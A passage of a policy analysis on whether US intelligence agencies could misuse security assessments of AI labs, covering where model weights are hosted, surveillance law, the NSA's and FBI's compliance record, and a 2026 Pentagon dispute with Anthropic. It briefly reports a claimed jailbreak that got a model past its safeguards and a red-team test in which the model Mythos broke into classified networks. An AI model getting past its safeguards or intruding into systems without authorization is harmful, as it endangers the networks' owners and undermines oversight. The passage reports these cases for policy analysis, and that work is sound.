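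Labs don't publish lists of where they keep their model weights, but analysts can infer some locations from how the models run. A computer needs the weights in its memory to generate an answer, so any site that runs a model for users must have a working copy. A site doesn't need a copy if it only forwards questions to servers in Virginia.

Amazon offers Claude and other models through a service called Bedrock. According to Bedrock's documentation, Amazon copies a supplier's model into accounts that Amazon controls in each region where it runs the model, and the supplier has no access to those accounts. Some of these regions are in Europe and Asia. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was using chips in the United Arab Emirates to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. This strongly suggests that copies of some American models were already running in the Gulf, though not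 necessarily the newest ones.

Labs can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit, and some recent chips can also keep them encrypted in memory outside the processor. These measures would defeat a simple tap like the one in MUSCULAR. They protect less well against someone with physical control of the building and plenty of time.

### The same weights in three countries

Suppose a lab incorporated in Delaware stores copies of its best model in its own data center in Virginia, at a site in Norway owned by its Norwegian subsidiary, and in a data hall in Abu Dhabi that it rents from an Emirati company.

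In Virginia, American agencies face the full set of limits and couldn't get a court order to copy an ordinary lab's weights. Foreign agencies face no equivalent American rule. British law, for example, lets GCHQ hack computers overseas under a warrant from a minister and a senior judge, and it doesn't exempt American companies. An attack on the Virginia site might break American criminal law, but the FBI can't easily arrest a foreign intelligence officer who stays in their own country. The lab's best protection is that the attacker has to work remotely or recruit an insider.

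The approval American agencies need to collect intelligence in Norway depends on whom they are targeting. They can target the Norwegian subsidiary without approval from a judge or the Attorney General, though the collection still needs a foreign intelligence purpose and must meet the conditions in Executive Order 14086. To target the Delaware parent, they need the Attorney General's approval under section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333. The lab would argue that anyone who takes its weights is targeting the lab, whoever owns the server. That seems the better reading, but an agency lawyer would make the first decision in secret, and a court might never review it.

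The NSA couldn't send someone to steal the disks, because its notes on the manual include physical searches among the techniques it isn't authorized to use. The CIA might, but it would also need the Attorney General's approval to search a US person's property abroad.

Norwegian agencies have more direct access. The police can seize servers with a court order. The foreign intelligence service generally may not collect against people in Norway, but a 2020 law lets it collect bulk data about communications that cross the border and search that data with a court's approval. These rules constrain the agencies, but the lab can't invoke them on the basis of being American.

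The NSA has the strongest reason to collect in Abu Dhabi, where a foreign company owns the site. The agency could reasonably want to know whether Chinese engineers have access to the building or whether chips are being diverted. It could target the owner under Executive Order 12333 without a judge's approval and might pick up the lab's traffic incidentally. Minimization would protect private information about the lab, but it is unclear whether the weights would count as information about a US person or as a product. The NSA would again need the Attorney General's approval to target the lab itself.

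The Emirati government has more power over a data center in the UAE than any foreign agency has over one in Virginia. It can pressure the owner, question the staff and control who enters, and a foreign tenant could expect little help from an independent court. The lab would have to rely on its contract, its encryption and the UAE's wish to keep receiving American chips. To address this worry, Saudi Arabia proposed a draft law in 2025 that would allow certain data centers to operate under another country's law, though this would depend on the host state continuing to honor the arrangement.

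### What allies can pass on

American rules don't bind an ally's agencies, so the NSA might hope to get from GCHQ what it can't lawfully collect itself. Section 2.12 of Executive Order 12333 prevents it from simply asking. The NSA's copy of the manual repeats the rule and forbids the agency to request or "participate in" activities that the order or the manual prohibits. The NSA therefore couldn't ask GCHQ to break into the Virginia data center, and it couldn't supply tools or staff for the break-in.

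But the rule covers only activities forbidden to the NSA itself. The agency may target a British or Norwegian subsidiary when it has a valid foreign intelligence purpose, so it may also ask an ally to target it. A subsidiary's place of incorporation therefore affects both what the NSA can collect and what it can ask allies to collect.

The rule also doesn't prohibit receiving information that an ally collected for its own reasons. If GCHQ learned something about an American lab while watching a foreign hacker, it could offer the information to the NSA. The manual limits how the agency keeps and shares information about US persons that others provide voluntarily. In a close partnership, it may be hard to tell a request from an offer, because each side knows what the other wants.

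Britain and the United States have long had an understanding that they don't target each other's people. This gives American labs some protection from GCHQ and gives DeepMind some protection from the NSA, but a company can't enforce it. In November 2013, the Guardian reported on a draft NSA directive from 2005 that would have allowed the agency to target British citizens without Britain's consent if American interests required it.

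An ally can also demand data directly from a company within its jurisdiction. In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups, according to the Washington Post, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. An American lab with a British subsidiary and British servers could face a similar order, and its US-person status would not protect it.

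## How well the agencies have kept to the rules

The limits protect an AI lab only if the agencies obey them, as the argument's third premise assumes. The public record contains a great many violations. Most seem to have been accidental, but a few large ones continued for years before a judge heard about them.

### The NSA, 2009 to 2017

In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began letting the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, and the NSA was allowed to search them only for numbers that it reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. But the agency kept an "alert list" of numbers, which its computers compared with each day's new records. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on that list had been found to meet that standard.

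Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem that month and told the court, which had been getting inaccurate descriptions of the list since 2006. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively" and required the agency to get the court's approval for searches case by case until September.

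The next major finding concerned "upstream" collection under Section 702, in which the NSA takes messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. Messages sometimes travel in bundles, for instance when someone loads a page of their inbox. The NSA's equipment took the whole bundle if any message in it was to, from or about a target. The government told the court about this in May 2011, nearly three years after the program began.

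NSA staff then examined a random sample of about 50,000 items. The court used the results to estimate that upstream collection brought in up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year, out of roughly 26.5 million items. That is only about 0.2%, but Section 702 forbids the NSA from intentionally collecting domestic messages. Judge John Bates found that the agency's procedures violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. He also noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting the scope of a major program. The NSA separated the riskiest bundles, shortened the time it kept upstream data and later deleted what it had collected before the fix. The new rules also banned searching upstream data for information about Americans.

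In 2013, The Washington Post published an internal NSA audit from May 2012 that Edward Snowden had leaked. The audit covered the agency's headquarters and nearby sites, where staff had recorded 2,776 incidents in a year. Many involved foreign targets whose phones the NSA was still monitoring when they entered the United States. In an older case, the agency intercepted a large number of calls from Washington because a programming error confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20.

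John DeLong, the NSA's director of compliance, replied that analysts ran about 20 million database searches a month and that the audit showed only about 100 errors in such searches. No court ruling followed. Walton told the Post that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" that the government gave it.

The ban on searching upstream data for Americans also failed. The NSA's inspector general and compliance staff found improper searches when they reviewed activity from 2015, but the agency told the court only in October 2016, about three weeks after a hearing on the program's renewal. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the delay on an institutional "lack of candor". The public version of her April 2017 opinion omits the number of improper searches, but it shows that, in one search tool, about 85% of the searches for certain Americans already under court-approved surveillance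 had broken the rules. The NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and deleted most of its older upstream data.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

FBI staff broke the search rules on a much larger scale. Many agents misunderstood the standard for searching Section 702 data or searched the data without meaning to. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the department's reviewers saw violations rise from about 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its systems and training in 2019, but serious violations continued through 2020 and 2021.

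The largest total, about 278,000 improper searches according to *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025), appeared in an April 2022 court opinion released in May 2023. Marquis blames misunderstandings, large "batch" searches and databases that included FISA data by default. Some of the searches had political overtones. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2026) lists protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress among the people whose messages FBI staff looked for without good grounds. A second opinion, released in July 2023, added a US senator, a state senator and a state judge. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court nevertheless approved the FBI's procedures in 2022, after considering the government's response to the failures.

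The 278,000 improper searches and the roughly 3.4 million searches for Americans that the FBI ran in 2021 don't give a reliable error rate, because the two figures cover different periods and reviewers checked only samples. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, but PCLOB found that one FBI user, who was looking for American victims of a Russian hacking campaign, ran almost all of the searches in the first half of 2021. Without that user's searches, the percentage would be much higher.

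Goitein also objects that from 2018 to 2024 the FBI never complied with a requirement to get a court order before reading certain search results in ordinary criminal cases. PCLOB agrees that the FBI never sought such an order, but mentions only a handful of known cases where the FBI needed one.

### The 2024 reforms

Congress responded to these violations with a law in April 2024, though much of it made existing FBI policies permanent. Before searching for an American, FBI staff must write down the facts that justify the search and get approval from a lawyer or supervisor. Within 180 days, the Justice Department must audit each search that the FBI identifies as being for an American. Staff also have to opt in to include Section 702 data in a search, and generally can't search that data solely for evidence of a crime.

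Searches for politicians and journalists need the approval of the FBI's deputy director. An AI lab is in neither group, so a search for its name needs only the ordinary approval, which the FBI has so far left to its lawyers. The FBI considered letting other supervisors approve some searches but told DOJ OIG it had decided against this for now.

The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be engaging in "widespread noncompliant querying". Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. But the review covered only the first year under the new law, and the inspector general declined to conclude that the problem was over. The following figures come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), except for the last row, which comes from PCLOB.

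| Date reported | FBI searches that reviewers checked | Searches that failed the standard |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A sample | 1.8% |
| April 2024 | A sample | 4.2% |
| September 2024 | A sample | 1.1% |
| March 2025 | 19,364 searches from 17 field offices | 171 (0.9%) |
| March 2025 | 4,732 searches labeled as being for Americans | 31 (0.66%) |
| October 2025 | All searches labeled as being for Americans, April 2024 to April 2025 | 0.7% |

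If the last row included searches that broke only procedural rules, such as the approval requirement, the rate would be 1.34%. The trend is encouraging, but the samples came from different offices in different months, so they aren't a precise measure of the FBI's improvement.

### The searches that nobody counted

The audits missed one method of searching. Since 2014, an FBI system had included a "participants filter", which let an agent looking at a target's messages pick a name from a list of the people the target had written to. The system then showed the messages involving that person. FBI staff treated this as sorting results they already had, so they didn't record a reason for each use or get approval for it.

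Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use was a new search. The FBI switched the filter off and later brought back a version that follows the search rules. By then nobody could reconstruct how often agents had used the old version, or how many of those searches had been improper.

PCLOB's staff think the harm was probably minimal, because the filter almost always returned messages that an earlier, approved search had found. Goitein replies that without records, no one can know the number of searches or the rate of violations. Both points are reasonable, but if the first search was for a foreign target, the filter let an agent single out an American in the results without ever explaining why.

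The issue came up again in the surveillance court's secret ruling of March 17, 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the judge renewed the program but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. CyberScoop reported that the court wanted agencies to count filtering for information on Americans as a search, and that the administration planned to appeal. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), WIRED reported that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records.

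The mention of the NSA matters because earlier disclosures about the filter concerned only the FBI. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of warrantless searches, has read the ruling and told other senators that it describes "serious abuses" (Wyden 2026). The judge still let the program continue, so presumably thought the agencies could fix the problem. The public can't check either reading because the government hasn't released the ruling. It missed a legal deadline of September 13 to do so, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible.

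### Other problems in the latest public ruling

The most recent public ruling on general compliance, issued by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in March 2025, described an NSA system that searched Section 702 data for phone numbers and addresses the agency was monitoring under Executive Order 12333. The NSA had not confirmed that these searches met the Section 702 standard, even though the executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does.

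In 2024 the court had already called the government's answers about this system "insufficient" and told the government to consider suspending the searches. The government replied that suspending them would significantly harm the NSA's reporting. In December 2024 it concluded that the searches were lawful because internal policies narrowed what the agency collects under the order. The judge was not fully persuaded and asked for more information.

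The NSA had also fallen behind in reporting its mistakes. When it learns that a target is in the United States or is an American, it has five business days to notify the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It was late 63 times between June and August 2024. In the next three months, after it moved to a new reporting system, it was late 889 times, with an average delay of about 11 business days. Those cases involved about 231 targets, less than 0.1% of the year's total. The government said the new system had delayed only the notices and had not caused more surveillance errors.

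A coding error at the FBI had a larger effect. A software update in November 2020 stopped one system from automatically deleting old e-mails and chats, and the FBI wrongly kept about 72.4 million items from several kinds of FISA surveillance. Staff opened 130,514 of them (about 0.2%) after the deletion date and shared information from them 193 times. The FBI has since deleted nearly all of the items. Despite these problems, the court found that, on balance, the agencies were likely to follow their procedures well enough to satisfy the law.

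### Why a low error rate can hide a lot

The NSA's most quoted statistic is its compliance rate for targeting, which PCLOB puts at 99.82% or better from mid-2021 to late 2024. Officials calculate it by dividing the number of known incidents in six months by the average number of phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar identifiers that the NSA was monitoring, then subtracting the result from 100%. With 300,000 identifiers, a rate of 99.82% would mean 540 incidents in six months. Late notices count as incidents, but the rate stayed at or above 99.82% even in the six-month period that included 889 late notices in three months, an increase from before.

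A single incident may also be anything from a typing error that affects one address to a software fault that affects thousands of people. Batch searches can inflate the FBI's count. If an agent searches for fifty phone numbers at once and two fail the standard, reviewers count all fifty searches as violations. In one six-month period, 5.29% of the FBI searches that reviewers checked broke the rules, but without one analyst's mistakes the figure would have been 1.61%. Results also vary by field office. Of the 17 offices in the court's 2025 figures, one failed on 46 of 396 searches, or 11.6%, while several had no failures.

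The rates also depend on which searches auditors see. The Justice Department checks every FBI search labeled as a search for an American, but agents sometimes use the wrong label. From September to November 2024, the government reported 2,275 searches for Americans and found 56 more that staff had labeled as searches for foreigners. Uses of the participants filter weren't labeled, so the rate left them out. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative office, found a similar weakness in how the FBI counted violations of its policy on assessments, which are early-stage inquiries. The count was too low because the FBI relied on staff to report themselves and on infrequent audits.

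For the same reason, a high compliance rate says little about reverse targeting, since auditors see an analyst's stated reasons but not the motive.

### What matters for an AI lab

The FBI's improper searches are the largest group of violations, but they are weak evidence of how the NSA would treat information from a lab assessment. The FBI is a different agency, and most of the searches resulted from poor training, bad software defaults and batch searches. They do show that staff will search for people of political interest if the system makes it easy, and a leading AI company can also become of political interest.

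The NSA's own failures are more relevant because they show how long misuse could go unnoticed. The NSA used the alert list for about two and a half years before the court learned how it worked. In 2016, the agency failed to mention the improper searches at a hearing, although its inspector general and compliance staff already knew about them. These failures were mostly unintentional. If an assessor passed what they had learned about a lab's weaknesses to colleagues who collect intelligence, the people involved would have a reason to hide it, so it would probably be harder to find.

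The court would also be unlikely to hear about it. It supervises surveillance under FISA, but not security reviews that a company has agreed to or collection under Executive Order 12333. There is far less public information about collection under the order, and the 2012 audit is a rare exception. About three-quarters of the audit's incidents (2,057 of 2,776) happened under the order, where no judge would review them. This doesn't prove that the NSA was more careless there, because it may have done much more of its work under the order.

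The NSA reports its violations of the order to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small panel of advisers chosen by the president. In December 2014, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued, the agency published about twelve years of these reports in redacted form. Similar figures don't seem to be available for recent years, so nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate for the overseas collection that leaves a lab most exposed.

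### The agencies' defense

The agencies can fairly answer that the system finds and corrects mistakes. Government lawyers or NSA staff discovered most of the problems described here, and the government reported them to the court knowing that a judge might restrict or stop the program. The court restricted the phone records program in 2009, and the NSA gave up a category of collection in 2017. Auditors are also strict, and can count a misspelled name as a violation.

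Deliberate abuse seems to be rare. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, told Congress that his office had confirmed 12 cases of intentional misuse of signals intelligence in about ten years. Several involved employees who spied on spouses or lovers. In 2014 PCLOB, which then had all five members, reported that it had seen "no trace" of attempts to use Section 702 for political ends or to deliberately get around its limits. It also argued that the program would be a poor tool for such misuse because it doesn't allow comprehensive monitoring of any American.

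Several layers of review now support those findings. Justice Department lawyers examine every NSA targeting decision and every search for an American by the FBI, the NSA or the CIA. A 2024 law also requires the court to appoint an outside expert each year to argue against or comment on the government's Section 702 procedures. Goitein complains that the law limits the issues these experts can raise and favors former officials for the role. There appears to be no public case of an agency deliberately using Section 702 data against an American technology company.

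This is good evidence for the part of the third premise that matters most to a lab. An NSA plan to spy on an American lab would break from the known pattern. The defense is weaker on whether deliberate misuse gets detected. Staff report accidents because they usually face little penalty for doing so, but someone who misused information on purpose could lose their career. Several of the cases Ellard described came to light only because the employee admitted what they had done, sometimes during a polygraph test.

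### The overseers in 2026

The defense also relies on institutions that have weakened since early 2025. PCLOB needs three of its five members for a quorum, but its April 2026 report still listed only one, Beth Williams, so the board could not vote on the report. Staff could publish it because the board had approved the project in December 2024, when it had a quorum. Without one, the board can't vote to open a new investigation. Even with all five members, it might have little to do with AI labs, because its legal mandate concerns efforts to fight terrorism.

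Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, who had previously been the NSA's. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Justice Department had only an acting inspector general, William Blier, when his office published its review of FBI searches in October 2025, according to DOJ OIG (2025). That same month, the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a group. Fox had advised Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, and would now oversee her office.

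An acting or politically connected inspector general can still do honest work, and the October 2025 review openly criticized the FBI's arrangements. It found that the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies. The FBI had also moved to fold the office into another division and abolish its top post, and the official in that post resigned in April 2025. PCLOB later counted seven auditors. Each week they review all of the FBI's searches for Americans, largely duplicating the Justice Department's work.

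The court remains the strongest of these checks, but the audits and search rules that Congress wrote in 2024 are in the part of FISA that lapsed in June. If Congress doesn't renew them before the court's current approval runs out, the agencies' own lawyers and inspectors general will have to do more of the work of catching violations. The NSA's inspector general would be especially important to an AI lab because that official is one of the few with both the access to discover that the agency had misused an assessment and a duty to report it. The president can remove the inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a reason.

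## Whether the national interest in AI leadership removes the motive

Weak oversight matters less if the agencies have no reason to break the rules. The argument's fourth premise is that they have none, because the United States gains so much from its lead in AI that an American agency would not want to exploit an American lab. If that is right, the gaps in the rules on foreign staff, overseas servers and incidental collection do little harm.

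### Why an agency would want the labs to be secure

Suppose the NSA discovers a flaw in a lab's backup system that would let an intruder copy the weights of its best model. The agency could keep the flaw secret and exploit it, but it has little need to steal a model that it can usually get by asking or paying. A Chinese or Russian service might find the same flaw, steal the model for far less than the lab spent training it, and use it to attack networks that the NSA defends. An NSA official who had known about the flaw and said nothing would then have to justify that decision.

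The policy documents of 2026 support this reasoning. NSPM-11, the White House directive of June 5 on AI in national security, sets the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It offers willing labs technical support similar to what the government gives military suppliers. In its December statement to Lotz, the NSA described its work with the labs as a way to "collectively defend" against foreign intelligence services. The agencies also use the labs' models, so an agency that weakened a lab would damage its own supplier.

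This argument is persuasive against the fear that the NSA would steal an American lab's weights or sabotage its training runs. It is less persuasive about smaller temptations, such as keeping a useful fact about a lab's customers or asking for more access than a test requires. These do the country little harm and may help the agency a good deal.

### The country, the agency and the administration

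The premise also treats three interests as one. The country has an interest in strong, secure labs and probably benefits from competition among several of them. The NSA wants to produce intelligence and keep government networks safe, since its leaders answer for those results. The administration in office wants its policies to succeed and companies to cooperate with them.

The country, the NSA and the White House may all want America to lead in AI and still disagree about what to do next. If a new model were very good at finding software flaws, for example, the country might gain most from letting hospitals, banks and software makers use it first to repair their systems. The NSA might prefer a few months to use the model against foreign networks before their owners patched anything. The White House might want to announce the release before an election, or to delay it because the developer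 had embarrassed the president. An NSA official advising on the release date would feel pressure from the agency's interest directly and from the White House's through the chain of command.

In its December statement, the NSA described a purpose of its own besides defending the labs, saying the collaboration was "simultaneously advancing research that improves national security". That is a legitimate goal for the agency, but it is separate from a lab's security, and a lab could achieve either without the other.

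### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the interests of the government and a leading lab publicly diverged. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

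In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location data on millions of phones, but until recently it lacked the staff to turn that data into individual profiles. Anthropic added that Claude might collect more about US persons than its user intended. The company was in effect declining to rely on the US-person limits.

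On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly for foreign saboteurs. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

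Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, e-mailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

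The department relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9. The dates for the Washington case come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | San Francisco trial court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on the military's sensitive computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
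| First ruling | March 26: blocked the measures for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the measures were unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known state | The appeal against the March order was on hold in August, awaiting the Washington ruling | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November |

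The two courts saw the government's motives very differently. The San Francisco judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext. The department first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't see, change or disable a model once the department has installed it, and the government's lawyers later argued instead that a future version might arrive already tampered with.

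In Washington, the government's lawyer presented the issue as one of trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The majority accepted the argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

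The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. The San Francisco court ruled against the wider measures, including the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it still wanted Anthropic's products. According to April news reports that the San Francisco judge later cited, the agency was starting to deploy Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. By August the NSA had obtained exceptions from the dispute, according to Defense One. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was also measuring how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.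 They described an experiment, and the report does not establish that the NSA had used the model to break into any foreign network.

A second dispute interrupted this work. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and the general-purpose Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

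The reason for the order is only partly clear. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reports that an administration official told Axios another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or used prompts to get past its safeguards. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way around a safeguard on Fable 5. The government had not released the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders had to rely on these accounts.

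A week after the order, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an official who said the agency's red teams had also lost access, because they had been given it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders. The NSA may have kept older versions.

The loss of Mythos probably hurt. That month, Senator Mark Warner had said that, according to General Rudd, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized test of internal networks, but even by that account, Mythos was a tool that a red team would not want to lose.

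GovCon Wire reported that in late June Commerce let an unspecified number of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with working to reduce the risks. By the end of August the administration had lifted the restrictions affecting the NSA.

### What the dispute reveals about motives

Hegseth and Amodei would both have said that they wanted America to lead in AI, but this shared interest did not prevent the government from treating a leading American lab as an adversary. The government took measures that, by Anthropic's estimate, could have cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

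Premise 4 fails as a general rule whichever court was right, though it may hold for most labs most of the time. If the San Francisco judge was right, the administration was willing to harm an American lab because of what its chief executive said in public. If the Washington majority was right, the department had good reason to suspect that an American lab might tamper with its own product. An agency with that suspicion would have a motive, which it could call patriotic, to find out what the lab was not telling it.

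Unlike its superiors, the NSA wanted the lab's product. It was trying out Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems. A Commerce Department order then cut off the agency's access to the newest version.

But the NSA director, who determines which models count as covered, reports to the secretary who designated Anthropic a risk. Executive Order 14409 gives the work on the classified benchmark to the Secretary of War "through the Director of NSA". An administration that wanted to punish a lab could press for a harsh finding or a slow test. Anthropic could challenge the designation within days because it was public. A lab would find it much harder to contest a classified verdict on its model, or even to show that the verdict was slanted.

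There is no evidence that this has happened. Neither the San Francisco judgment nor the reporting on Mythos alleges that the NSA misused an assessment of Anthropic, passed on what it learned from one, or spied on the company. The quarrel began over contract terms, and the main actors were the president, Hegseth and Hegseth's staff. No public report suggests that the NSA tried to obtain Mythos 5 covertly after losing access to it. That is modest evidence for premise 4, because the agency had the skill to do so and an obvious use for the model, but apparently waited for Commerce to relent.

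The US-person limits on collection played almost no part in this dispute and could not have prevented the harm, because the government used procurement and export law against Anthropic. The company defended itself with the First Amendment, the right to due process and procurement statutes.

### Speed as government policy

NSPM-11 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. But agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, for reasons that include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. An intelligence agency could therefore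 keep working with a lab that the rest of the government had dropped.

Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into use quickly. Government Executive (2026) linked the directive to a growing belief in the White House that security agencies were adopting the technology too slowly. It tells agencies to work closely with AI companies and to get the newest models to their staff "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers and close the gap between what the public can use and what their staff can use.

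Like other intelligence agencies, the NSA must adopt the newest AI models quickly, so it has a customer's impatience for them. At the same time, it helps labs protect the models through its AI Security Center, and its director shares responsibility for writing standard methods of testing AI for national security use.

### How shared goals could make an assessor too kind

Suppose the NSA reviews a lab's defenses a month before the lab finishes a new model. The reviewers find that 300 employees can copy the weights without anyone else's approval. A proper fix would take four months and slow down the research, and other NSA analysts are waiting for the model. The reviewers could call the problem severe and urge the lab to stop until it is fixed, or call it moderate and accept a promise to fix it by the fall. They could reach the second verdict without lying, because severity is a matter of judgment,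 and a team that wants the model soon will find the lab's promise easier to believe.

This is still a conflict of interest, even if the agency wants fast progress for public-spirited reasons, because that wish could influence its judgment of the lab's defenses. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the same body promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. That objection did not depend on the commission having bad intentions.

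Speed is a legitimate national goal, and someone in the government should weigh it against the risk of theft. A defender of the NSA could argue that the agency should therefore consider speed in its reviews, but the White House needs an accurate account of the risk to make its own decision. It might reasonably accept a higher risk of theft to avoid a four-month delay. If the reviewers have already played down a weakness because fixing it would cause delay, the White House will see only a moderate weakness and won't know there was a choice to make. The lab's board would be misled in the same way.

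Limits on collection don't prevent this kind of bias, because everything the reviewers know comes from the lab, and they don't intercept communications or target anyone. They could comply fully with FISA and Executive Order 12333 and still reach an equally generous verdict. Premise 4 doesn't prevent the bias either, because the agency's commitment to American leadership is what tempts it to be lenient. The more sincerely the NSA wants American labs to develop their technology "at full speed", as it put it in December, the greater the temptation.

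### Whether fear of theft makes the agency strict

The natural objection is that an agency that wants America to stay ahead in AI should strongly fear losing the model weights. Theft would give a rival the lead immediately, whereas a four-month delay would only shorten America's lead. The NSA also knows how foreign intelligence services work better than a commercial auditor does, so it is less likely to underestimate them.

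Events in 2026 give this reply some support. The Commerce Department's order made two of the country's best models unavailable to everyone because of a reported jailbreak. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work on breaking encryption, which the administration had asked the labs to pause. Klare (2026) concluded in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the two June directives signaled a "more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration had given companies a fairly free hand. An agency with this stance seems more likely to exaggerate a lab's weaknesses than to excuse them.

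But nearly all of this strictness concerns what a model can do and who may use it. The government can be strict about releasing a model and lenient about how the lab guards it. If it holds back a public release but keeps its own access, the NSA gives up little and may gain some months in which few others have the tool. But if the NSA insists that a lab rebuild its internal security before training anything else, the agency has to wait for the next model along with everybody else. The June order is only a partial exception because, although the NSA lost access under it, the Commerce Department imposed it.

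The consequences of the two possible mistakes also appear at different times. If a review delays a model, the lab and the agency's own analysts complain within days. A lenient review may seem successful for years, because a foreign service that copied the weights would try to leave no trace. Even if the theft were discovered, it would be hard to prove that a stricter review would have stopped it.

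Fear of theft probably outweighs the wish for speed when a weakness is glaring and it is obvious how a thief would exploit it. For the many defects that are serious but tedious to fix, the wish for speed could easily matter more. The NSA has published no assessment of a lab's defenses, so outsiders cannot tell which concern influences its judgments more. A second team with no use for the models could review some of the same labs. If its findings were consistently harsher, that would suggest the NSA had been too lenient.

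## What an agency learns when a lab invites it in

An agency assessing a lab seldom needs to collect anything covertly, because the lab hands over accounts, documents and sometimes an unreleased model. This counts against the argument's fifth premise, that the conflict of interest is the temptation to collect intelligence on the lab. The US-person limits mostly govern what an agency takes without permission, and they restrict an agency much less when the lab has invited it in.

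### What consent changes

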